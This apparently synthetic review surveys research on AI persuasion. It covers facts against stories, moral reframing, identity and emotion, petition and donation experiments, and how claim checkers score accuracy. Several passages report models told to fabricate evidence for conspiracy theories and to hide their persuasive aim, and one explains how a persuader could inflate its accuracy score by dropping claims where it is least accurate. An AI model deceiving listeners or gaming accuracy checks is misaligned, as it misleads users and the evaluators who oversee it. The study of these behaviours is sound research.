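Model size doesn't reliably predict accuracy among the most advanced models. In one of the UK studies, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 points less accurate than its August 2024 version. The two versions are probably about the same size, so the difference seems to come from the later stages of training.

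Costello and colleagues found even larger differences in a fourth study, which randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The prompt again allowed each model to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
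|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Among the three models that mostly followed the researchers' instructions, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief the most, and the one with the most false claims raised it the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini's average was lower partly because it readily dropped the argument. But the models that lied more had no obvious advantage.

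GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had been told to stay truthful, though its prompt contained no such rule. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and refused in 15.6%. People who talked with it ended up believing the theory less, although it had been instructed to convince them of it. The study does not show what in OpenAI's training produced this behavior. It does show that a model can keep to accurate claims even when a user explicitly allows it to lie, and that in this case the model mostly argued the opposite side as a result.

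A persuader can also make many claims with high accuracy when the facts favour its position. Under the truth rule, GPT-4o still made about a dozen central claims per conversation, and only 4.0% of those it made against the conspiracy theories were false. It lowered belief by 11 points, so it did not need another kind of appeal.

### Where true evidence runs short

A truth rule should push a persuader away from evidence more strongly when its side has less true evidence. Standard GPT-4o was equally free to lie when arguing for or against the conspiracy theories, but 22.8% of its claims for them were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. The fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false, so a persuader arguing for them had little true evidence to use. On the UK policy questions, both sides usually have some. Someone arguing about high-speed rail, for example, can cite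 true figures on costs or journey times. That may be why telling Llama to fabricate changed its accuracy so little, although Llama may also have followed the instruction poorly.

These rates give *q*, the chance that a claim is false, in the earlier formula, where a factual claim is worth *b* − *λq*. Its persuasive value is *b*, and *λ* is the penalty for a false claim. Suppose again that *b* = 0.3, *λ* = 1 and a story is worth *s* = 0.1, all invented values. An average claim against a conspiracy theory has a 4.5% chance of being false and is worth about 0.26, far more than the story. An average claim for the theory has a 22.8% chance of being false and is worth about 0.07, less than the story. The same penalty would therefore give only the persuader arguing for the theory a reason to switch to stories.

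Under the rule, GPT-4o found safer claims to make for the theories, and only 5.9% of them were false. But these claims also seem to have been less convincing. GPT-4o made about as many claims as before, yet in the conversations where it did argue for the theory, it raised belief by only about two-thirds as much. If *b* falls by a third, to 0.2, a safe claim is worth 0.2 − 0.059, or about 0.14. That is still more than the story is worth, but with *λ* = 2 the claim would be worth only about 0.08, which is less than the story. A persuader can therefore run short of good evidence while it still has plenty of true statements to make, and how soon it turns to stories depends on how well stories work and how heavy the penalty is.

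Evidence can also be scarce because few facts bear on the question. Whether Britain should keep its monarchy depends partly on what the monarchy costs, but for many people it depends more on fairness, tradition or attachment. Here *b* may be low for true and false claims alike, and a persuader might favour moral or emotional appeals even without a truth rule. A moral argument about the monarchy would therefore not by itself show that the rule had changed anything, so an experiment on the hypothesis would need to compare the mix of appeals on the same question with and without the rule.

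## How well do stories, moral reframing, identity and emotion change opinions?

A persuader that must stay factual has a reason to switch to stories, moral appeals or emotion only if these persuade people nearly as well as the facts they would replace. They usually don't change opinions that much. Most studies use messages written by people, and they find either little difference between these appeals and evidence or a modest advantage for evidence. Stories work better when the listener has a personal stake in the issue, and people remember them longer than statistics.

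### Stories against statistics

A story can persuade by absorbing the listener. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) called this absorption transportation, in which people picture the events, feel with the characters and come away with beliefs that fit the story. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) report in *Learning From False Stories* that such beliefs persist even in readers who know the story is fiction.

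Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled earlier studies in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*. Across 40 results from 7,132 people, exposure to a story had a correlation of .19 with attitudes that fit the story. For beliefs, the correlation was .17. If the two groups are the same size, a correlation of .19 means their average attitudes differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. A chatbot's anecdote may have a smaller effect, because much of the research on stories concerns longer works. Groves and Green, for example, analysed 377 findings from 77 experiments on narrative radio, television and film.

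Stories clearly have some effect, but whether they have more than statistics seems to depend on the outcome measured. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention*, Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that in health campaigns, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) also found that stories strengthened intentions, as well as people's sense of risk. Statistics influenced attitudes only under some conditions, and worked better when the figures were local.

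Whether anecdotes or statistics persuade more may depend on how involved the listener is. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health problem or an issue that affects the listener directly, and less persuasive when it was low. In the speed limit example, Maya's near miss might persuade a parent on Alder Street, while the injury figures might do more for a voter across town. The AI experiments so far have mostly used national policies, elections and conspiracy theories. Many participants probably had little personal stake in these subjects, which may have favoured facts.

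These studies also tend to compare one anecdote with one set of figures. A chatbot that stops using evidence gives up a couple of dozen claims per conversation, so it could lose much more persuasiveness than these studies suggest.

### Do stories last longer?

Most AI experiments measure opinion minutes after the conversation, which could understate the value of stories. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked 985 people to guess the chance that a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive. Each person judged three products. They saw a statistic about one, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. They saw a single review of another, with a story of six or seven sentences, such as a diner's account of stale fish and a rude waiter. They saw nothing more about the remaining product. They guessed straight away and again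 a day later, and accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $30.

The table shows how far each kind of information moved the average guess from its starting point of 50%.

| Information | Effect straight away (points) | Effect a day later (points) | Share of the effect that remained | People who recalled its type and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 | 5.6 | 27% | 27% |
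| Story | 18.3 | 12.3 | 68% | 61% |

The statistic was slightly more persuasive than the story at first, but less than half as persuasive a day later. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports nearly the same rates of fading.

Forgetting accounts for the difference. Among people who still remembered which kind of information they had seen and which way it pointed, the effects of stories and statistics lasted almost equally well. Graeber and colleagues argue that people easily mix up one bare figure with another, while a story's details make it distinctive. Consistent with this, the gap between stories and statistics grew when the researchers raised the number of products from one to three and then to six. The emotional tone of a story mattered less. People recalled 61% of the stories whose details matched the review's verdict and 49% of those with neutral details,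 compared with 27% of the statistics.

A chatbot that recites twenty-five facts could therefore leave its listener remembering very few of them. But GPT-4o's conversations kept more than a third of their effect for a month, whereas Graeber's laboratory statistics lost nearly three-quarters of theirs in a day. People may hold on to a conclusion after forgetting the figures that led them to it, especially on a subject they already had views about.

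A rough calculation shows how slowly the effect of stories would have to fade to make up for their weaker start. Suppose an ordinary conversation has an initial effect of 100 units and one without facts has 22 to 41, the range in the experiments that banned facts. If the effects faded at the rates Graeber found, the ordinary conversation would have 27 units left after a day and the one without facts 15 to 28, so stories would at best match it. If the ordinary conversation faded at the rates found for GPT-4o, it would have 36 to 42 units left after a month. A conversation without facts that started at 41 would have to keep about nine-tenths of its effect or more to match that, and one that started at 22 could not.

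Longer-term evidence points the same way. In September 2026, five to ten months after their contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants rate the same issues again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The humans had relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening in most of their conversations. If such appeals had a more lasting effect, the humans should have kept a larger share of their effect than the AI, which argued from facts. They kept about 5%, compared with 14% for the AI. This evidence is indirect because the conversations also differed in length and speed, and the uncertainty range for the humans' remaining effect includes zero.

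The effects of stories are also harder to undo. Musolff and colleagues gave 1,500 people an analyst's recommendation about an invented company, either alone or with a supporting story, then told them whether the information was really about that company or a different one. People who learned it was about a different company should have returned to their starting guess. Their guesses stayed about 1 point away from it after a bare recommendation and 4.2 points away after a recommendation with a story. Stories with neutral details had no such lasting effect, so it seems people could not set aside the favourable or unfavourable details.

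About a third of this leftover effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them. The effect is small compared with that of an AI conversation. But if it carries over to politics, a persuader's story could keep influencing a listener who has learned that it doesn't apply, while a retracted figure would have little effect.

### Moral reframing

Moral reframing should work because people judge a policy partly by whether it fits their values, and political opponents tend to argue from their own values instead of the listener's. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer popularized the idea. In a 2013 experiment, they gave Americans a pro-environmental message about pollution and contamination that appealed to purity, a value conservatives tend to hold more strongly than liberals. The message largely closed the gap between the two groups' environmental attitudes. In 2015 they reported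 similar results on other subjects, including that conservatives supported universal health care more after reading an argument based on purity than after one based on fairness.

These experiments show that an argument based on the listener's values can be more persuasive than one based on someone else's. They don't show that it is more persuasive than evidence, because the competing messages weren't fact-heavy. The technique also depends on the writer choosing the right value, and matched messages sometimes backfire.

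In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, AI models told to use moral reframing, which means fitting arguments to the listener's moral values, persuaded less than models simply told to be persuasive. This may be because the models had to work out a stranger's values from a few typed messages, whereas Feinberg and Willer knew their participants' politics and wrote the messages in advance. Following the instruction may also have left the models less room for facts.

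Moral reframing should help most with people who oppose the persuader's position, but factual arguments also persuade them well. In the contests against human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to argue mainly by giving information. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of human persuaders.

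Research on tailoring messages to individuals gives moral reframing only mild support. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that personalization often makes AI messages more persuasive, but it also cites a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts in which single messages that a model tailored to particular people were no more persuasive than general ones. In the Polish election experiment, removing personalization reduced the AI's persuasiveness far less than removing facts did.

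### Emotion

Feelings can change what people notice, how seriously they take a risk and how hard they think about a message. Researchers usually test emotional appeals against cognitive ones, which address people's beliefs and reasoning. *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) combined 133 samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 people. Emotional appeals worked better than cognitive ones in collectivist societies, which put more weight on the group than on personal goals, but the two were about equally effective in individualist societies, which put personal goals first.

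This limits how far the AI results apply. The experiments that tested AI persuaders without facts took place in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the large policy experiments took place in the United Kingdom. Researchers usually class most of these countries as individualist. A model might lose less persuasiveness by giving up facts in more collectivist countries, although nobody has yet tested this.

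Particular emotions can do worse than the average. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion*, which covers 6,805 people, found no detectable effect of anger on attitudes (a correlation of −.03). Anger helped when the message also made strong arguments, when the anger was relevant to the subject and when the message told people what they could do about the problem. A persuader that turned to anger because it had run out of arguments would lack one of these conditions.

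Showing emotion can also lower people's opinion of the speaker. In six experiments with nearly 6,400 people, the political scientist Talbot Andrews found that Americans distrusted emotional comments in their news and social media feeds, according to Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas*. People liked the commenter less but cared no less about the issue. An AI persuader could avoid some of this by arousing the listener's feelings without claiming any of its own, as the message about the sound of brakes does.

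Few direct tests use AI-written messages. Marusich and colleagues, summarizing work by Simchon and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025), report that prompts for emotional messages seem to produce less persuasive text than prompts for logical or unemotional ones. Their own experiment suggests that fluent explanation matters more than emphatic language. In it, 320 people made predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, with the help of GPT-4o's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

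Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Stronger language did not meaningfully change how accurate people's decisions were. The explanations, which the paper calls narratives, are prose accounts of a prediction rather than stories about people and events, so these results provide little evidence about storytelling.

### Identity

Identity appeals should work because people look to groups they belong to for guidance, and because disagreeing with the group can feel like leaving it. Of the four appeals, identity has the least direct evidence from AI persuasion, and no experiment covered here isolates it. The closest test is the norms instruction used by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, but a model can follow it by quoting opinion polls, so the test mixes identity with evidence.

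Models seem to make little use of group pressure without being prompted to. In the simulated conversations that Poungpeth and colleagues analysed, models rarely or never appealed to what other people would approve of, created time pressure or made threats. People replying on Reddit did all three. The researchers suggest that models either lack the social standing to use such techniques or have learned in training to avoid them.

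An AI persuader's main obstacle may be its lack of social standing. "People who have lived around here for years look out for one another" is more convincing from a neighbour than from a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the human and AI persuaders in their contests were all strangers to the people they talked with, and that messages between friends can be unusually effective. An AI could pretend to be a local, but then it would not be staying factual.

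The conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues gives a hint about beliefs tied to a person's identity. The conversation without facts had almost no effect on the few people whose theory was central to their worldview, although GPT-4 was not trying to use identity appeals.

### When human persuaders rely on these appeals

In the contests between AI and human persuaders, the humans could argue however they liked. They included ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. In 71% of the conversations, the human persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which the human relied mainly on information, and they were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI's.

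This tie probably reflects how few facts the humans used, though it could mean that stories and facts work equally well. After Hackenburg and colleagues coached them, the debaters made 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they had been making about three. The unrestricted AI made about 37. If the fact-led human conversations contained only a few facts each, the study compared stories with only a small amount of evidence. A person who can type only a few claims in ten minutes gives up little by telling a story instead, while a chatbot gives up most of the facts it could have presented.

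The humans' other skills seem to have added little. When the researchers compared human and AI persuaders with the number of claims held equal, the humans were 0.9 points less persuasive in one analysis and 1.4 points more persuasive in another, which included an AI that had to write short, slow replies. Chance could explain both differences. Warmth, storytelling and a feel for the other person's values might still have added a point or two. The persuaders also chose and reported their own approaches, so they may have told stories mainly to people who seemed unlikely to respond to facts.

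### Messages that people call persuasive

One small experiment seems to favour stories. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans and assigned each a controversial question, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. Two groups debated the question with GPT-4o, which took the opposite side and, in one group, also had personal information about the participant. A control group read a statement for the opposite side and could search the web.

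The researchers used a second model to label the persuasion strategies in GPT-4o's messages, and participants marked the messages they found persuasive. Participants marked 50% of the messages that used a personal story, the highest share for any strategy, and 34% of those that used a logical appeal.

This result is about how persuasive people said a message was. Opinions changed only slightly more in the debate groups than in the control group. On a five-point scale, people who debated the ordinary chatbot changed their answer by 0.12 points more than the control group, and those who debated the personalized one by 0.18 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant.

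Three other features make the ratings a poor guide to how well stories persuade:

- The ratings come only from the 73 participants who reported changing their opinion, so they leave out everyone whom the model's stories failed to move.
- The stories were the participants' own. GPT-4o had no experiences to tell, so it repeated and built on what the person had said. One participant marked such a reply as persuasive and became more confident in the view they had started with.
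- GPT-4o gave ground during the debates, moving about 1.2 points on the five-point scale towards the participant's side. People may have called a reply persuasive because it agreed with them.

The contests against human persuaders also show how ratings can mislead. When the researchers forced the AI to write short, slow replies, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like, even though it was less persuasive. An AI persuader that learned from ratings of individual messages might tell more stories than one that learned from measured changes in opinion.

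### What an AI persuader loses by giving up facts

Without facts, an AI persuader would probably be about as persuasive as an untrained person. In the first two contests, the AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average. If it kept 22% to 41% of that, its effect would be roughly 3 to 6 points. Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and the debaters by 8.3. This estimate is rough because it combines experiments with different subjects and models. It suggests that the AI would lose its advantage over people in any one conversation but could still hold very many conversations.

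The loss would probably be smaller on subjects that affect the listener directly, such as their own health, and in countries where emotional appeals work better. It might be larger on questions about what happened, such as those raised by conspiracy theories.

A persuader who must stay factual can still combine a story with a true figure rather than choose between them. In a further experiment, Graeber and colleagues asked people who had seen a statistic to imagine what a typical review might look like. This didn't change their guesses straight away, but it increased the statistic's influence on their guesses a day later. The persuader in the speed limit example could therefore keep the true comparison of energies at 30 and 20 mph and add Maya's story to help people remember the comparison.

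## Do the findings change when the aim is action rather than opinion?

The findings change in one important way. Telling AI models to use facts about an issue made them better at changing opinions, but it worked slightly worse than telling them to use emotion, identity or concrete plans when the aim was to get people to sign a petition. A persuader that wants signatures might therefore lose little by relying less on such facts. But factual conversations also made people more likely to sign, and in a separate experiment an AI that used facts about what a donation achieves raised far more money than professional fundraisers did.

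### Two experiments with real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. They used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs. Each person first rated their support for one petition and for the organization behind it on seven-point scales. Most then talked with a leading AI model for an average of five turns and seven minutes. The researchers told the model to persuade the person to sign the petition without revealing this aim. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

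Afterwards everyone could sign a petition. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive updates from the organization, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. Compared with the control group, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The two experiments used different models and instructions, and some of the petitions differed, so the larger figure doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in between.

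In the first experiment, people who had talked with the persuader also gave the organization 8 pence more of a study bonus, on average. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with that organization when the researchers offered to move it to another charity. They made only 2.3 more clicks on a tedious task that let them click a screen up to 100 times to raise more money. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

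### Opinions and signatures did not move together

The first experiment had 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. One told the model to use facts about the petition's subject, another told it to use facts about the organization, and the third was a prompt from a pool of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts. The versions that changed opinions more did not tend to produce more signatures, as they should have if changing opinions is what makes people sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

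These two correlations are weak evidence by themselves, because they rest on 15 and eight data points. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment, and the range is wider in the second. They also compare versions of the conversation, not individuals, so a person who comes to support a petition may still become more likely to sign it.

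People's reports of how much they learned provide better evidence. In the first experiment, the versions people said they learned most from also tended to change opinions most, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation between learning and signing was −0.15. The second experiment gave nearly the same figures, 0.85 and −0.16. Such a large gap in both experiments is unlikely to be due to chance.

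The instructions also affected opinion and action differently. In the first experiment, telling a model to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. Signing rose by about the same amount with both, 12 points with the facts instruction and 13 with the random prompts. In the second experiment, the same instruction was among the most effective of the eight at changing opinion but the least effective at getting people to sign.

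### Eight ways to get a signature

For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues took earlier research's most prominent explanations of why people act and turned each into an instruction for a model. About 1,000 people talked with a model following each instruction.

| Strategy | What the researchers told the model to do | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | Use any of the other seven strategies, or none, as the conversation required | 23.7 |
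| Implementation Intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment Escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional Activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images, other people's perspectives and talk of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity Labeling | Encourage the person to see themselves as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
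| Anticipated Regret | Ask the person to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information: Impact Efficacy | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information: Issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

Four strategies ranked between the third-best and the worst, so their rows show a range. Since all eight strategies averaged 19.7 points, these four must have averaged about 19. Three of them relied on emotion, identity and regret, and those three averaged between 18 and 20 points, depending on how well the fourth, Impact Efficacy, did. That is 2 to 4 points more than facts about the issue. Chance could shift each strategy's result by up to about 4 points, so the order of the middle strategies means little, but the eight strategies differed by more than chance would usually produce.

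These three strategies are non-evidential appeals. Suppose the AI persuader in the speed limit example wanted a signature on a petition for the 20 mph limit. Under Emotional Activation, it might use the message about the sound of brakes outside the listener's house. Under Identity Labeling, it might write, "You told me you look out for the children on your street, and you're someone who acts on what you believe." This appeals to the listener's identity as an individual, whereas the earlier message about locals appealed to group membership. Under Anticipated Regret, it might ask the listener to imagine hearing about a crash next spring and remembering that they had closed the page without signing.

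The best single strategies, however, were Implementation Intentions and Commitment Escalation, which use neither stories nor appeals to feeling. With Implementation Intentions, the persuader might suggest that the person open and sign the petition as soon as the chat ends. With Commitment Escalation, it might ask whether children should be able to cross the road safely, then whether a lower speed limit would help, then whether the person would sign. A persuader that gives up facts can therefore help a willing person to act, without telling stories or arousing feelings. None of the eight strategies was storytelling or moral reframing, so the experiment gives no estimate for either.

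The strategies also changed only what the model emphasized. As the researchers describe them, none banned facts, so a model trying to arouse outrage about the treatment of pigs could still quote figures. Conversations in which facts were banned, like those about conspiracy theories and elections, might do worse than the ones in the table.

### Persuading and mobilizing

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes people's minds, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. To see which the AI was doing, Hackenburg and colleagues separated people who had strongly supported their petition beforehand from everyone else. The rise in signing came mostly from the strong supporters, while opinions changed mostly among the others. The researchers found that this pattern did not arise only because strong supporters had little room to move up the scale.

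This division helps explain why facts about the issue did so little to increase signing. Someone who already thinks seats in parliament should match votes has less need of another reason to think so. They may never have seen the petition, or may have meant to sign something like it and never done so. An opponent who learns something new may move from 2 to 3 on the seven-point scale and still not want to sign. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to be supporters.

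The AI may also have succeeded simply because it brought up the petition and asked people to sign. Even the weakest strategy had about four-fifths of the average effect. The control group's conversations were about another subject, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the persuader's words from that of spending several minutes on a cause and being asked to sign. A control group whose model only described the petition and asked for a signature would show how much the eight strategies added.

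A field experiment suggests that asking people to act may account for much of a campaign's effect. Baron, Foos and colleagues (2021), in *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops*, found that advocacy organizations could use email to get their supporters to put pressure on legislators, but that the email itself, and not necessarily its message, had the greatest effect. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that the main difficulty in using AI to mobilize people may be getting them to engage with it at all.

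### Outrage and guilt

Theories of protest give emotion a larger role than the petition experiments do. In the social identity model of collective action, for example, people act when they identify with a group, are angry about an injustice to it and believe the group can bring about change. Leach (2025), in *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, looked for this effect of anger in posts about petitions. According to Neuroscience News, the data covered more than 1.2 million X posts linking to nearly 25,000 Change.org petitions.

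Posts that expressed more moral outrage got more likes and reposts, but the petitions they linked to did not get more signatures. Among petitions whose posts had spread equally widely, more outrage went with slightly fewer signatures, according to PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign*. Words about taking action, belonging to a group and helping others went with more signatures. These are correlations, and petitions that make people angry may differ from others in ways that also affect signing. The data also come from public posts, where readers can share their anger without doing anything else, whereas a chatbot can follow an emotional message with a request.

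Guilt may be a poor way to raise money. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used a language model to label the strategies in conversations where a persuader asked someone to donate to charity. Trying to make the other person feel guilty was associated with lower odds of donating (odds ratio 0.60, where 1 means no difference). Reciprocity, which appeals to people's sense that they should return a favour, was associated with higher odds (2.41).

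The replies showed a similar pattern when scored from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average reply scored 0.37, but replies to guilt scored 0.02, replies to fear 0.19 and replies to appeals to unity 0.23. Appeals to commitment and consistency received the most positive replies, at 0.54, which fits Commitment Escalation's good result in the petition experiment. But the persuaders chose their own strategies, and some may have tried guilt only after the other person had begun to refuse. The model that produced the odds ratios also predicted donations only modestly better than guessing.

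### Facts that raise money

The clearest evidence that facts can move people to act comes from the final experiment in the series that compared AI with expert human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, each held typed conversations with people who had received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to that charity. People did not know whether their partner was human. The researchers told the AI to use only one strategy, sharing concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

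People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than a control group that had discussed a non-political subject, while the canvassers raised giving by 6.6 points. Each point is one penny of the £1 per person, so these figures don't measure how many more people donated. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave, which averaged 12.9 pence more with the AI.

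The facts in this experiment were about the issue, like the fall in injuries in the speed limit example. A fact about impact would be that the council must debate any petition with 500 signatures and that this one has 480 (both figures are invented). It would show a supporter why their own signature matters, which another figure about injuries would not. A persuader can still get such a fact wrong, so a factuality constraint would apply to it, but a charity or campaign with good records should have some true ones to offer.

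The experiment does not show that impact facts raise more money than emotion or stories would. The AI had only one strategy, and it differed from the canvassers in many other ways, including the speed and length of its messages. In the petition experiments, persuasive conversations raised the donated share of the bonus by only 4.9 points, but this comparison doesn't settle the question because those experiments used older models, other charities and bonuses from 50 pence to £4.

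The conversations may also have contained more than facts. Afterwards, people rated how strongly they had experienced the seven effects that the single strategies in the petition experiment were meant to produce. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, with the largest gaps in planning (15.0 points on a 100-point scale) and commitment (12.6 points). The gap for information about impact was 10.3 points. Perhaps the AI used its facts to lead people towards a plan and a promise. The researchers offer another explanation, that people who felt convinced gave their partner high marks for everything.

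The effect did not last. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect this time, and the difference between them was 1.4 points, with an uncertainty range from −2.2 to 5.0. The AI's effect on opinions, though, had remained detectable for months. The fading may matter little for a single appeal, since the charity keeps what people gave on the day, but a charity that depends on monthly donations would need a lasting effect.

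### When a persuader has less reason to keep its facts

Under the earlier formula, a persuader trying to change opinions should drop evidence only if the penalty for falsehood, *λ*, is heavy. When the aim is to collect signatures, an appeal to emotion or identity (*s*) seems to be worth at least as much as a fact about the issue (*b*) before any penalty applies. Even a small penalty could therefore push a persuader towards emotion, identity or commitment, and the persuader might move that way without one.

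But a persuader that must stay factual can still use true facts, and emphasizing something else gained only a few points. It could also combine facts with other approaches, as the Mega strategy allowed, or use true facts about impact. The best choice also depends on the listener. The persuader can skip the evidence with a strong supporter and help them sign, but someone who is unconvinced may need the evidence before they support the cause.

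These conclusions apply to low-stakes actions by paid participants. Signing a petition took an email address and a few seconds, and donations came out of a bonus participants had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future research test higher-stakes behaviours such as vaccination and dieting. People may want more evidence before they accept a vaccine than before they sign a petition. If so, facts about the issue could matter for action after all.

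## What do accuracy checks miss in a story or an emotional appeal?

Accuracy checks score factual claims, so they miss most moral and emotional appeals, which make none. Stories are full of specific details, but a checker usually can't look them up, and even a true story can mislead through an unstated conclusion. People who talk with a misleading AI don't reliably notice that it is misleading them either.

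### How a claim checker works

Researchers check long conversations by passing them through a series of AI models. For the conversations in which GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues used four steps:

1. A small model, GPT-5 mini, listed the specific factual claims in each message and skipped opinions, advice and rhetoric.
2. The same model sorted the claims into six types and kept only concrete ones that somebody could verify. This removed vague generalities, inferences, moral and political judgements, and statements too basic to matter.
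3. It then labelled each remaining claim as supporting or opposing the theory.
4. Sonar Pro, a model with live web search, scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true).

The researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false. In the three GPT-4o experiments, the model made about 35 claims per conversation, but only 12 or 13 were concrete enough to pass the filter.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a simpler accuracy check for the UK policy conversations. GPT-4o extracted the checkable claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored their accuracy. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. The researchers calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation, then averaged those shares.

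Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy. Their results correlated with the models' at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. This is good evidence that the method measures claim accuracy well. But the fact-checkers were looking for the same thing as the models, so we can learn little from their agreement about what the messages implied or left out.

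The models extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, so at least 30% of the messages must have had no claims.

### Scoring the five speed-limit messages

The table estimates how a checker like the one in the conspiracy study would treat the five messages about the 20 mph limit.

| Message | Claims listed | Claims left after the filter | Claim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (injuries, journey times, energy) | 4 | 3 | 100% if the figures are real |
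| Story (Maya and the driver) | 5 | 0 to 5 | Depends on how the checker treats private events |
| Moral reframing (the duties of drivers) | 0 | 0 | No score |
| Identity (driving like a local) | 1 | 0 | No score |
| Emotion (the sound of brakes) | 0 | 0 | No score |

The filter drops one claim from the evidence message, that the remaining crashes do less harm, because it is an inference. The identity message does contain a factual claim, that long-time residents slow down by the school without a sign. A roadside speed survey could test this, but the filter would probably discard the claim as too general. The method used for the UK policy conversations had no separate filter, so it might have kept it.

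Maya's story has the most factual statements of the five: her age, the ball, the metre between her and the car, where the driver parks and what he says. Its point is that a lower limit would save children like Maya, but it leaves listeners to draw that conclusion themselves.

A conversation without claims has no claim accuracy, so Hackenburg and colleagues left such conversations out of the average. That is a sensible way to compare how truthful models are when they state facts, but a persuader can raise its average by making no claims in the conversations where it is least accurate. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in half of its conversations and 60% accurate in the other half, for an average of 75%. If it replaces its claims with stories and feelings in the worse half, those conversations drop out and the average rises to 90%, even though its remaining claims are no more accurate than before.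 A model may or may not learn to exploit this.

A conversation with one true figure and nine frightening messages scores 100% for accuracy, the same as a conversation with 25 true claims. Researchers can show the difference by reporting the number of claims next to the accuracy score, along with the share of conversations that make no claims.

### How a true story can mislead

In an invented city with 1,000 streets, 20 streets (2%) had a serious crash last year. Two residents each guess 5%. One persuader tells the first resident a true story about a boy, Sam, who broke his leg and missed six weeks of school after a car hit him on Alder Street in March. Another persuader tells the second resident that 20 of the 1,000 streets had a serious crash, but gets the year of the last speed-limit change wrong.

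| What the persuader used | Claim accuracy | Guess before | Guess after | Distance from the true 2%, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true story about one crash | 100% | 5% | 15% | 3 points, then 13 points |
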